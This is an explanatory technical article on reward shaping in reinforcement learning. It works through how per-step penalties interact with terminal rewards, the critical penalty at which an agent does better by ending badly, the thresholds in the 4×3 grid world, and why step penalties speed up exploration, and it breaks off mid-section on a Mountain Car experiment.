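# Reward shaping and the effect of per-step penalties on sparse terminal rewards

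## Returns, step penalties and how a success can score below zero

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer defines the task by choosing the rewards. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to these to speed up learning. A very common task design gives one reward for reaching a goal and subtracts a small amount for every step on the way. Over a long run, these subtractions can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, so the program can do exactly what its designer wanted and still finish with a negative score. Whether this does any harm depends on what else the program could have done.

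### The vocabulary, in one maze

This example uses a maze of 100 squares with one entrance and one exit, where the shortest route between them takes 50 moves. The *agent* is the program that moves through the maze. Its *state* is the square it occupies, and its *actions* are moves in the four directions. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was but still counts as a step. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can be fixed (always move left at this corner) or partly random (move left seven times in ten). At the start of training, the agent has no map, and its policy amounts to wandering.

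One run from the entrance is an *episode*. It ends when the agent walks through the exit, which is a *terminal state*, meaning the task is over and no further reward can follow. A wandering agent may take a very long time to get there, so designers usually add a *time limit*, here H = 200 steps, after which the software puts the agent back at the entrance. The Farama Foundation calls the first kind of ending *termination* and the second *truncation* in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post about its library of test tasks. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) distinguish time limits that belong to the task from those that exist only in training, to give the agent more varied experience. In this maze, nothing after step 200 counts.

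After each action, the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of all the rewards in an episode. Because chance usually affects the return, the agent is trained to increase its expected return, which is the average over many episodes. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy.

Many designers also apply a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplying each reward by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the exit counts for about 0.61 on step 50 and about 0.22 on step 150. With γ = 1, it counts for 1 at either step.

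### Why designers charge for steps

The simplest reward for the maze is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. This is a *sparse reward*, which is the same everywhere except at a rare event. A *dense reward* varies from step to step, for instance by giving a small reward for each move that brings the agent closer to the exit. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) observe that sparse rewards are easy to understand and implement, but that practitioners use them less because current algorithms struggle to learn from infrequent signals.

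Without discounting, the simple version has a second weakness. An agent that leaves in 50 steps and one that leaves in 150 both score 1, so nothing favours the shorter route. Designers can fix this with discounting or a *step penalty*, a fixed amount c subtracted at every step, and they often use both. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, trained simulated robots to drive to a point inside a building. They explain that the terminal reward encourages the robot to finish successfully, while the constant penalty encourages it to finish quickly. Souza and Velho (2020), who trained a virtual dog to collect objects in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Level Character Control*, describe the time penalty as widely used for this purpose.

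Two robot-navigation papers from October 2026 still use a step penalty. *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026) weights a success at 400 and each step at −0.5, alongside six other reward terms. *GLST* (2026) combines a success bonus with a constant penalty meant to discourage idling and detours.

A designer can also drop the terminal reward and keep only the step penalty. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a reward of −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent gets the highest return by reaching it as quickly as possible. They call this an extreme form of sparse reward, since the reward is the same at every step and only the total distinguishes a good episode from a bad one.

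*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) uses the same −1 per step in a task where a car must climb out of a valley, but calls it a dense penalty signal because it gives the learner feedback on every move. Both "dense" and "sparse" are partly accurate, since the learner receives a penalty at every step but the penalty never changes. Under the definition above, a constant step penalty is sparse.

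### The sum

Suppose the agent reaches the exit on step T. It receives the *terminal reward* G once and pays c on each of the T steps, the last one included. Without discounting,

return = G − cT,

which is negative as soon as T is larger than G/c. Let G = 1 and c = 0.01, so that the break-even point is 100 steps. An agent that takes the shortest route scores 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. An agent that blunders about and leaves on step 150 scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, although it too has solved the maze.

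A success can still score below zero when rewards are discounted. In an episode of T steps, discounting reduces the terminal reward G to γ^(T−1)·G, and the per-step penalties of c add up to c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, c = 0.01 and G = 1, the return is negative for any success at step 70 or later. This threshold comes sooner than it would without discounting, because discounting shrinks the terminal reward much more than the early penalties. Discounting also keeps the total penalty from exceeding c/(1 − γ), which is 1 here, however long the episode lasts.

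These figures are ordinary. Unity's *Example Learning Environments*, a set of practice tasks from the maker of the Unity game engine, includes two with the same reward and step penalty, +1.0 and −0.01. The Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, a standard beginner's task on a 5×5 grid, allows 200 steps. The agent gains 20 for delivering a passenger and loses 1 on every other step, so any delivery after step 21 scores below zero. Yokoyama and colleagues give a reward of 2.5 for success and subtract 0.01 per step, over at most 500 steps. They also reward progress early in training, but once they have phased that out, a robot that arrives after step 250 has a negative return.

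When each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds nothing, every successful episode has a negative return. Vasan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hits a 100-step limit three times, receives a penalty of 20 for each reset, and then reaches the goal 25 steps later. They count all this as one successful episode with a return of −385.

### The ranking decides, and zero has no special place in it

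A learning algorithm that maximises return only has to determine which of two policies scores higher. As Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a performance measure ranks all policies, and that ranking determines which are best. A policy that ranks first is the best whether its return is +10 or −385.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the ordering with a toy driving task in which a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten and completes the rest safely has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks that driver above one who stays parked, though most people would disagree with that ranking. Subtracting 20 from all of these returns gives −10 for the safe trip, −16 for the reckless driver, −20 for the parked car and −70 for the crash, and the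 order stays the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for tasks with an infinite horizon, adding the same constant to every expected return, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change their order. The same arithmetic applies to episodes that end.

The rule does not cover adding a constant to the reward at *every step*, because a long episode would receive the constant more times than a short one. The table shows the maze's outcomes under the original reward, with and without discounting, and under the two kinds of addition, both without discounting.

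| Outcome | Return | Return with γ = 0.99 | 2 added to each return | 0.02 added at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit on step 50 | +0.5 | +0.22 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Exit on step 150 | −0.5 | −0.55 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Exit on step 200 | −1.0 | −0.73 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| No exit by step 200 | −2.0 | −0.87 | 0 | 2.0 |

A designer who dislikes seeing negative returns can remove them by adding 2 to each return, which changes nothing else. Adding 0.02 at each step also removes them, but it ruins the task by turning the 0.01 penalty into a 0.01 bonus. The best plan is then to wait until the last moment to leave, and an agent that never leaves outscores one that takes the shortest route.

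The first column also shows why a negative return for a success is harmless in this maze. An episode can end only at the exit or at the time limit, so a failure incurs the penalty on all H steps and returns −cH. A success on step T incurs it on at most H steps and also receives G, so its return, G − cT, is always above −cH, whatever the size of c. With H = 200, the slowest possible success scores −1 and a failure scores −2. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) calls a reward order-preserving if successful runs score above unsuccessful ones, a definition that doesn't require successful runs to score above zero.

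The argument depends on the penalty applying to every step, including idle ones. Pardo and colleagues use a small grid in which each move gives a reward of −1 but standing still gives 0. A time-aware agent there correctly learns to stay put when it has too little time left to reach a goal. If standing still carried no penalty in the maze, doing nothing for 200 steps would return 0, which is better than the success at −0.5.

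Any single success still scores higher than any single failure, but a policy that succeeds more often does not necessarily have a higher expected return. If a policy reaches the exit with probability p, its expected return is pG minus c times its average episode length. A policy that always succeeds on step 150 therefore scores −0.5. A policy that leaves on step 50 in 60% of episodes and runs out of time in the other 40% has the same expected return, 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5, so a learner that maximises expected return has no reason to choose the reliable one. The size of c determines how much speed can make up for lower reliability. At these settings, raising the success rate by one percentage point adds exactly as much to the expected return as shortening the average episode by one step.

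### What a negative return does damage

Negative scores for successful episodes mislead people. Researchers follow training by plotting average return against the amount of experience, and it is natural to read a curve below zero as an agent that keeps failing. In the Taxi task, an agent that delivered every passenger on step 71 would average −50, while a run that times out with no illegal pick-ups or drop-offs scores −200. Someone who knows only that a delivery earns 20 could easily conclude that the first agent had learned nothing. The tie in the maze is worse in one respect, because even a reader who knows all the settings cannot tell from an average of −0.5 whether the agent leaves the maze every time or six times in ten.

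Reporting success separately from return solves this problem. *OpenSocInt* (Sanchez, Reinke and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for robots that move among people, gives 500 for reaching the goal and subtracts 5 for every step before the final one, so on those two terms alone a success after step 101 would score below zero. Its graphs show the percentages of test episodes that end at the goal, in a collision and at the time limit, instead of returns. They make it easy to see that one of the four learning algorithms ended up avoiding people perfectly but never reaching the goal.

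Other designers ensure that a success never scores below zero by keeping the step penalty c no larger than G/H, which for the maze means at most 0.005. *Multi-agent navigation based on deep reinforcement learning and traditional pathfinding algorithm* (2020) explicitly requires this, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.0001. Unity's two-a-side football task sets the penalty at one divided by the maximum number of steps, against a reward of 1 for a goal, and Souza and Velho chose their 0.0005 by roughly the same reasoning. Smaller penalties make the curves easier to read, but they also change the trade-off between success and speed. Halving the maze's penalty to 0.005 makes a percentage point of success worth two steps instead of one.

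All of this assumes that the agent has no other way to end the episode, but many tasks offer one. Unity's GridWorld has wrong exits, which end the episode with a reward of −1.0. The robots of Yokoyama and colleagues decide when to stop, and stopping in the wrong place counts as a failure but also ends the step penalties. If the maze had a trapdoor beside its entrance that ended the episode on the first step with no terminal reward, taking it would return −0.01, which is better than the −0.5 the agent got for finding the exit on step 150. How large can a step penalty be before the agent does best to fail on purpose?

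## When a step penalty makes a bad ending the best choice: shortest-path problems and the 4×3 grid world

A step penalty of any size was safe in the maze with a single exit. Shortest-path theory, which usually involves only costs and no rewards, extends that result to tasks without a time limit. The result no longer holds when there is a trapdoor, because the agent can reach this worse ending in fewer steps than the goal.

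### When the goal is the only way out

In an ordinary shortest-path problem, a traveller chooses a road at each junction to minimise the total distance to a destination. In a *stochastic* shortest-path problem, the traveller's choice only sets the odds of arriving at each of the next junctions, and the aim is to minimise the expected total cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, trace the problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who in 1962 studied how to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time.

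MIT's lecture slides *Markov decision processes* (2026) turn such a problem into a reinforcement learning task by making each reward the negative of the step's cost, giving 0 at the goal and leaving out discounting. If every step has a positive cost, every return is negative, as in the −1-per-step tasks of Vasan and colleagues.

The theory depends on whether a policy is *proper*, meaning that it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every state. Any other policy is *improper*. The IIT Madras course notes *Stochastic shortest path problems* give an example with two junctions, each joined to the destination by a road of cost 1. A policy that shuttles between the two junctions never reaches the destination, so its cost grows without limit.

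Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that at least one optimal policy is proper, assuming that a proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one state. A penalty on every step, however small, guarantees the second condition.

Their argument starts from any proper policy and its expected cost from each state. A new policy takes, in each state, the action with the lowest expected cost if the old policy is followed afterwards. The new policy costs no more than the old one from any state, so its cost is finite everywhere, which means it must be proper too. When the number of possible actions is finite, repeating this eventually produces a policy that no switch can improve, and that policy is optimal.

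The step penalty also removes an ambiguity that a sparse reward can create when there is no discounting. Under the best policy, a state's value is the highest total the agent can get from the next reward plus the expected value of the next state. This is *Bellman's equation*, and many learning algorithms adjust their estimates until they satisfy it. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example where estimates can satisfy the equation and still be wrong. Restated in terms of rewards, the example has two junctions, A and B. From A the agent can leave and receive 1, or move to B and receive no reward. From B it can only return to A, also with no reward.

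The correct value of both junctions is 1. But the equation also holds if both are worth 5, because each can get that value by leading to the other. An algorithm that began with those estimates would never correct them. With a penalty of 0.01 per move, going round the loop once subtracts 0.02, so A's value would have to equal itself minus 0.02. This is impossible, so only the correct values satisfy the equation.

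The guarantee fails if the agent can wait without penalty. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, Bertsekas and Yu (2013) allow loops with zero or negative cost and warn that an improper policy may then be optimal. Pardo and colleagues' grid has such a loop, because standing still gives a reward of 0. If the penalties for moving to a goal add up to more than the goal's reward, the best plan is to stand still forever.

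### The critical penalty

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allow negative as well as positive costs, so their theorem also covers tasks with a terminal reward and a failure ending. Reaching a goal worth G has a cost of −G, and crashing has a cost of L. Both lead to the same "destination", the end of the episode. Under the theorem, a best policy is still sure to end the episode, but it could do so at either the goal or the crash.

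Suppose that the agent can reach the goal on step T or a failure ending on an earlier step k. The goal gives G and the failure gives −L. Without discounting, the two returns are

goal: G − cT

failure: −L − ck.

Failure scores higher when −L − ck > G − cT. Moving the penalties to one side gives c(T − k) > G + L, or

c > (G + L)/(T − k).

This is the *critical penalty*. The numerator is the difference in reward between a good and a bad ending, and the denominator is the number of steps the agent saves by failing. With G = 1, L = 1, T = 30 and k = 2, the critical penalty is 2/28, or about 0.071.

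| Step penalty c | Goal on step 30 | Failure on step 2 | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.4 | −1.04 | Goal |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1.1 | Goal |
| 0.1 | −2.0 | −1.2 | Failure |

The return for succeeding falls below zero once the step penalty c exceeds 1/30 (about 0.033), which is less than half the critical penalty of 0.071. Between these two values, succeeding is still the agent's best option even though its return is negative.

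The maze with a trapdoor has G = 1, L = 0 and k = 1. The shortest route takes 50 steps, so the critical penalty is 1/49, or about 0.020. The maze's actual penalty is 0.01, so an agent that knows this route does better by going to the goal. For an agent whose only known route takes 150 steps, the critical penalty is 1/149, or about 0.0067, so the trapdoor gives a higher return. T in the formula is the number of steps the agent needs with its current skill, so a penalty that is harmless to an expert can make a learner choose the trapdoor.

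The lower the reward for failure, the larger the step penalty can be before failure becomes the best choice. With exits worth +1 and −1, as in Unity's GridWorld, and a penalty of 0.01 per step, the wrong exit scores higher only if it is more than 200 steps closer than the right one.

Most policies do not lead to one ending with certainty. If a policy reaches the goal with probability p, fails otherwise, and takes N steps on average, its expected return is

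pG − (1 − p)L − cN = p(G + L) − L − cN.

The −L on the right is the same for every policy that is sure to end, so only the sum G + L affects their order. Paying 2 for the goal and 0 for a crash ranks these policies exactly as paying 1 and −1 does. When policy A succeeds more often than policy B but takes longer, B scores higher once

c > (G + L)(p_A − p_B)/(N_A − N_B).

If A always succeeds on step T and B always fails on step k, this reduces to the first formula.

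### Discounting turns the penalty into a bonus for ending

The earlier formula for the discounted return of a success covers any ending once a general terminal reward X replaces G:

γ^(T−1)·X − c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

Here X is G at the goal and −L at a failure ending. Splitting the second term into its two parts gives −c/(1 − γ) and +cγ^T/(1 − γ). The second part contains the factor γ^(T−1), like the terminal reward, so the two can be grouped:

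return = −c/(1 − γ) + γ^(T−1)·[X + γc/(1 − γ)].

The first term is the return from wandering forever, and it does not depend on what the agent does. The rest is what the agent would get if steps had no penalty and every ending gave an extra reward of γc/(1 − γ). A step penalty is therefore equivalent to a bonus for ending the episode in any way, good or bad. The same quantity appears when a constant penalty is written as a potential, a number attached to each state.

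With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, wandering for ever returns −1 and the bonus is 0.99, so a goal worth 1 counts as 1.99. Successes from step 70 on score below zero, and one on step 500 scores about −0.987. But success always adds a positive amount to the −1, so even a very late success beats wandering for ever.

With a penalty of 0.01 per step, a crash worth −1 counts as −1 + 0.99 = −0.01 once the bonus for ending the episode is added. This is below zero, so crashing is slightly worse than wandering forever, and the agent should avoid it however far away the goal is. If the penalty doubles to 0.02, wandering forever returns −2, the bonus rises to 1.98 and the crash counts as +0.98. Crashing on step 2 then returns about −1.03, which is better than reaching the goal on step 113 or later.

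Solving for the critical penalty, with d = T − k for the steps saved by failing, gives

c = [(1 − γ)/γ] · (L + γ^d·G)/(1 − γ^d).

For G = L = 1, a goal on step 30 and a failure on step 2, the critical penalty is about 0.072 at γ = 0.99, almost the same as without discounting. Without discounting, the critical penalty shrinks towards zero as d grows, so any penalty makes failure the better choice if the route to the goal is long enough. With discounting, it never falls below L(1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 here, so a step penalty under that level never makes failure the better choice, however long the route is.

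This protection disappears if failing carries no penalty (L = 0), because the lower limit is then zero. In the maze with the trapdoor, a discount factor of 0.99 lowers the critical step penalty for the 50-step route from about 0.020 to 0.016, because it shrinks the distant reward more than the penalties along the way.

### The 4×3 grid world

So far the agent has fully controlled where it goes. In *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig add chance to the problem with a grid of four columns and three rows.

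| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | Exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | Wall | | Exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | Start | | | |

The agent starts in the bottom left corner, square (1,1), with the column given first. It can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall or the edge, it stays where it is. Each square other than the two exits gives a reward r, normally −0.04, which is a step penalty of 0.04. There is no discounting, so reaching the +1 exit after 10 moves gives a return of 0.6.

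Russell and Norvig vary r and show how the best policy changes. As long as r is negative, the agent should always go up from (1,2) and right along the top row. The best action depends on r only in the other five squares, which are the start, the rest of the bottom row, and (3,2), which is next to the −1 exit.

**Between −0.0221 and 0**, the step penalty is so small that the best policy never risks entering the −1 exit. In (3,2), the agent walks left into the wall, so it cannot slip right into the −1 exit. It stays put eight times in ten and otherwise slips up or down, leaving the square after five moves on average. In (4,1), directly below the −1 exit, it walks down into the bottom edge until it slips left, which takes ten moves on average. Starting from (1,1), the agent always reaches the +1 exit, after 7.7 moves on average.

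**At −0.04**, the penalties for repeatedly walking into walls add up to too much. The agent goes up from (3,2) and left from (4,1), accepting a 10% chance of slipping into the −1 exit on each move. It is still cautious in (3,1), where it passes up the shortcut of up, up and right. Instead it goes back through the start and along the top, which takes seven moves if nothing goes wrong.

The decision is close under the formula for uncertain endings. The shortcut is about 4.3 moves shorter on average, which adds 0.17 to the expected return at this penalty. It also raises the chance of ending at −1 from 2.6% to 12.2%. Ending at −1 instead of +1 lowers the return by 2, so the extra risk subtracts about 0.19, slightly more than the shorter path adds.

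**Between −0.4278 and −0.0850**, the saving outweighs the risk, so the agent takes the shortcut from (3,1). It also continues right from (2,1) instead of turning back. From the start it still goes up, because both routes to the +1 exit take five moves and the upper one is safer.

When the per-step reward is **below −1.6284**, the agent heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1. It moves right along the bottom row, then up from (4,1) into the −1 exit. From (3,2), it moves right into the same exit, although the +1 exit is only two moves away.

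**Above 0**, every step adds reward, so the agent never leaves and its return grows without limit. Its choice of move matters only in the three squares next to the exits, where it moves away from them. Discounting would change this result. A positive r turns the bonus for ending into a loss of γr/(1 − γ), the discounted value of the step rewards the agent gives up. With γ = 0.99, that loss is smaller than the +1 exit's reward as long as r is below about 0.0101, so leaving is still best up to that point.

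### All the thresholds

These ranges leave gaps, and Russell and Norvig mention that six more policies are optimal at other values of r. *Exercise 17.7* is to find every threshold for the same grid. Its hint is that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with r, so each policy is a straight line on a graph of value against r. The line's slope is the average number of moves, and its height at r = 0 depends on how often the policy reaches each exit. The best policy changes where two lines cross, and the critical-penalty formula calculates that point.

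Solving the equations for the whole grid gives eight thresholds below zero. The table lists them in order of increasing penalty, each with the results from the start state once the penalty passes it.

| Penalty rises above | Square that changes | Old action → new action | Episodes ending at +1 | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0221 | (4,1) | down → left | 100% | 7.7 |
| 0.0274 | (3,2) | left → up | 98.6% | 6.7 |
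| 0.0448 | (3,1) | left → up | 98.6% | 6.7 |
| 0.0850 | (2,1) | left → right | 97.3% | 6.4 |
| 0.4526 | (4,1) | left → up | 96.4% | 6.3 |
| 0.7311 | (1,1) | up → right | 81.1% | 5.9 |
| 1.5643 | (3,1) | up → right | 20.6% | 5.1 |
| 1.6497 | (3,2) | up → right | 11.0% | 5.0 |

In the third edition, −1.6284 should be −1.6497, and −0.4278 should be −0.4526. In the course slides *Expectimax and Utilities*, Smith gives −1.65 for the first figure and starts the most cautious range at −0.03 instead of −0.0221. The −0.03 fits the point where (3,2) changes, −0.0274, after rounding.

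The change in how later versions of the example assign rewards does not explain these differences. In the third edition, the reward belongs to the square, so the agent receives a penalty for every square it leaves, including the last one before an exit. In the later version, the reward belongs to the move, and the move into an exit gives only +1 or −1. In the notebook *MDP*, Hahsler programs the later version and finds that the start is worth 0.745, compared with 0.705 in the third edition. All the other squares are also worth 0.04 more, because each episode has exactly one fewer penalty, and adding the same amount to every return cannot move a threshold.

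Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, maps the best action in every square for each of the textbook's penalty ranges. For penalties above 1.6284, the map still shows the agent moving from (3,2) towards the +1 exit, but that action is best only until the penalty reaches 1.6497.

### Where the agent starts to fail on purpose

As the step penalty rises, the agent first chooses the −1 exit deliberately in (4,1), at a penalty of 0.4526. From there it can go up into the −1 exit or left to (3,1) and on towards +1. It switches to the −1 exit when the value of being in (3,1) drops below −1. Going left leads to the +1 exit in 77% of episodes and takes 4.5 moves on average. Going up takes only 1.5 moves on average but leads to +1 in just 9% of episodes, after a lucky slip. The formula therefore gives a critical penalty of 2 × (0.77 − 0.09)/(4.5 − 1.5), or about 0.45. If the agent never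 slipped, it would need four moves to reach the goal and one to fail, and the critical penalty would be 2/3. Slips lower the critical penalty because they make the route to +1 longer and less certain.

An agent at the start switches to the −1 exit only at a much larger penalty. The −1 exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five, so choosing the −1 exit saves only one move. Without slips, the critical penalty would be 2. With slips, it is 1.5643, where the agent in (3,1) stops going up and heads for the corner below the −1 exit. The expected return from the start turns negative at a penalty of about 0.15, but from there up to 1.56, more than ten times as large, the best policy still reaches the +1 exit in at least 81% of episodes.

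The success rate then falls from 81% to 21% at a single threshold. A graph of the best expected return against the penalty would show only a slight bend at that threshold, because the policies that are optimal on either side of it both have an expected return of about −8.6 there.

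## Why a penalty per step can speed up learning (1991–1996)

The thresholds for the grid world show what an agent should do once it knows its surroundings. At the start of training, it doesn't know where the goal is, and a reward given only at the goal can't guide it until it has been there at least once. Between 1991 and 1996, researchers worked out how long this first search can take and found that a penalty on every step can shorten it enormously.

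### A learner with nothing to go on

Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. Q-learning stores a number for each action in each state, the *Q-value*, which estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each move it updates the Q-value of the action just taken. If actions have no random effects, the update can be a simple replacement:

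new Q-value = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state),

where the highest Q-value in a terminal state counts as 0.

Whitehead started every Q-value at 0 and gave a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else. Until the agent reaches the goal, each update replaces 0 with 0 + γ × 0, which is still 0. The agent therefore has no record of which actions it has tried, so it wanders at random.

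How long it wanders depends on whether random moves tend to lead towards the goal or away from it. Suppose the goal is 10 steps away and no state is more than 50 steps from it. In Whitehead's model, if 45% of the moves lead away from the goal, the search takes about 100 steps on average. At 50% it takes 910 steps, and at 55% more than a million. Above 50%, the average grows exponentially with the distance from the goal to the farthest state. Whitehead expected many interesting tasks to be above 50%, since a robot that assembles an engine by fitting parts together at random will mostly make useless or harmful moves.

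The maze is an easier case. Each passage has one move in each direction, and a random walk with no time limit would find the exit in at most about 20,000 steps on average. Koenig (1997) calculates the average for three harder layouts in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*. Each layout is a row of n states with the start at one end and the goal at the other. Every state before the goal has one action that leads forward, and all except the start also have actions that lead back.

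| Layout | Actions that lead back | Average steps for a random walk | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | One, to the start | 3·2^(n−2) − 2 | 766 | 786,430 |
| Quicksand | Two, each to the previous state | 2^(n+1) − 3n − 1 | 2,017 | 2,097,091 |
| "Complex" | One to each earlier state | More than (n − 1)! | More than 362,880 | More than 10^17 |

Whitehead's remedy was to give the learner either a critic who comments on its moves or other agents to watch. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved that Q-learning does not need such help if the designer changes the rewards or the starting values. They developed the analysis further in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996).

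### The same corridor under two rewards

Koenig and Simmons compare two ways of rewarding an agent for finding a goal. The *goal-reward representation*, which Whitehead used, gives 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, so it needs discounting to favour short routes. The *action-penalty representation* gives −1 for every action and nothing extra at the goal, as Vasan and colleagues' reward does. When an episode can end only at the goal, both make the shortest route the best policy, so any difference in search time comes from the learning process.

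A simple example is a corridor of four squares, with the start in square 1 and the goal in square 4. The agent can move left or right, except in square 1, where it can only move right. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value and, to make the task harder, goes left in a tie. The table shows each action's Q-value after the agent has taken it. The third column is for the action penalty without discounting, with all values starting at 0. The last column is for a goal reward with higher starting values, discussed below.

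| Step | Move | −1 per step, values start at 0 | +1 at the goal, values start at 1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | −2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2 to 3 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | −2 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 2 to 3 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 3 to 4 (goal) | −1 | 1 |

On step 2 the agent has no reason to prefer either direction and goes left. The update adds the penalty of −1 to the best value in square 1, which is also −1 by then, so going left from square 2 is now worth −2. When the agent returns to square 2, it goes right, which is still untried and worth 0. The same thing happens in square 3.

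With the goal reward and values starting at 0, an agent that breaks ties to the left would move back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever. An agent that breaks ties at random would need 9 steps on average, only slightly worse than 7, but the gap grows quickly in layouts that send the agent back.

An agent that only remembers which actions it has tried can still be slow. Koenig analyses a method that counts how often the agent has taken each action and always picks the least used. In the reset layout, this method can need 3·2^(n−2) − 2 steps, the same as the random walk's average. Q-learning with a penalty does better because each update also includes the best value in the next state. The agent therefore avoids actions that lead to places where it has already tried everything, and favours actions with something untried beyond them.

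### Why the search has to end soon

A short calculation gives a limit on the length of the search. The sum of all the Q-values minus the highest Q-value in the agent's current state starts at 0. It falls by exactly 1 per move, because each move replaces the highest Q-value in the old state with −1 plus the highest in the new state. After the seventh move in the corridor, the five Q-values add up to −7 and the goal counts as 0, so the difference is −7.

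No Q-value can fall below the true value of its action, which is minus the number of steps to the goal if the agent takes that action and then follows the shortest route. The search can therefore last no longer than the sum of these step counts over all actions, which is 13 for the corridor. With 20 states, the limit is 550 steps for the reset layout, 604 for quicksand and 2,641 for the "complex" layout.

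With n states and no duplicate actions, there are fewer than n² actions before the goal, and none has a step count above n. The limit therefore grows no faster than n³, the bound that Koenig and Simmons prove. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) add that no algorithm that has to try an action to learn its effect can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. In the "complex" layout, any such algorithm may happen to try every backward action first, which takes at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 1,330 for 20 states. Drawing a map along the way does help in some other layouts. In one they describe, which has 21 states, Q-learning can need 495 steps, while a version with a map needs at most 194.

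The proof assumes that actions have no random effects, that the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and that each update replaces the old value completely. It also assumes a finite number of states, with a separate Q-value for every action in every state. The agent must be able to reach the goal from every state, which rules out trapdoors and −1 exits. The penalty makes an agent try actions it hasn't tried, which would include any that lead to a trapdoor. The bound covers only the time until the agent first reaches the goal, and learning the shortest route can take longer.

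### Optimism about the untried

Koenig and Simmons also found that the goal reward works just as well if the Q-values start at 1 instead of 0. With γ = 0.9, the first update in the corridor replaces 1 with 0.9, so the action just taken has a lower value than an untried one. The agent makes the same seven moves as it did under the penalty, as the last column of the table shows. Koenig proves more generally that both agents make the same moves until they reach the goal if they break ties in the same way, and that the n³ bound applies to both.

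In both cases the starting values are *optimistic*, meaning at least as high as any return the agent could get. Zero is optimistic when every step gives a reward of −1, because every return is then negative. When the only reward is 1 at the goal, a starting value of 1 is optimistic, but 0 is too low.

The penalty doesn't help a learner that starts with the wrong values. With γ = 0.9 and −1 per step, wandering forever gives a return of −10. If every Q-value starts at −10, the first update gives −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, so the values don't change and the agent still walks at random.

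*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to learners that use neural networks. In a task that never ends, subtracting c from every reward affects learning in the same way as raising all the starting values by c/(1 − γ). For c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that means starting at 1 instead of 0. A related proof covers shaping rewards based on potentials. In a grid world with a reward of 1 in the far corner, subtracting a constant made Q-learning find the goal much sooner. It also outperformed a method that gives the agent extra reward for visiting rarely seen states. As the maze showed, a constant shift can change the best policy when episodes end, although the paper argues that it never does.

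Many designs combine a step penalty with a terminal reward. The sign of a return does not affect how policies rank, but in these designs it can affect exploration if the Q-values start at 0. Suppose the maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and a penalty of 0.01 per step. Until the agent first reaches the exit, it receives only penalties, so it searches just as it would under −1 per step. Positive values then spread back from the exit along the route it found. If that route takes fewer than 100 steps, every action on it ends up above 0. An agent that always follows the highest Q-value will then never try the untested actions beside the route, which are still at 0, even if one is a shortcut.

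Optimism accounts for more of the benefit in some methods than in others. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) tests an exploration method whose extra rewards are all negative and vary from state to state, with Q-values starting at 0. Competing algorithms explored faster when given optimistic starting values but still stayed well behind this method, so in that case the varying rewards must have helped beyond the effect of optimism.

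### Restarts in a deeper valley

A 2026 experiment indirectly supports the idea that a step penalty makes the search easier. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* tests whether sending an agent back to the start at random moments during training, without erasing what it has learned, helps it learn. One of the tasks is the valley climb known as Mountain Car, where the car's engine is so weak that it must rock back and forth to get out. The experimenters moved the left boundary from −1.2 to −1.7, which creates a deep trap on the side away from the goal.

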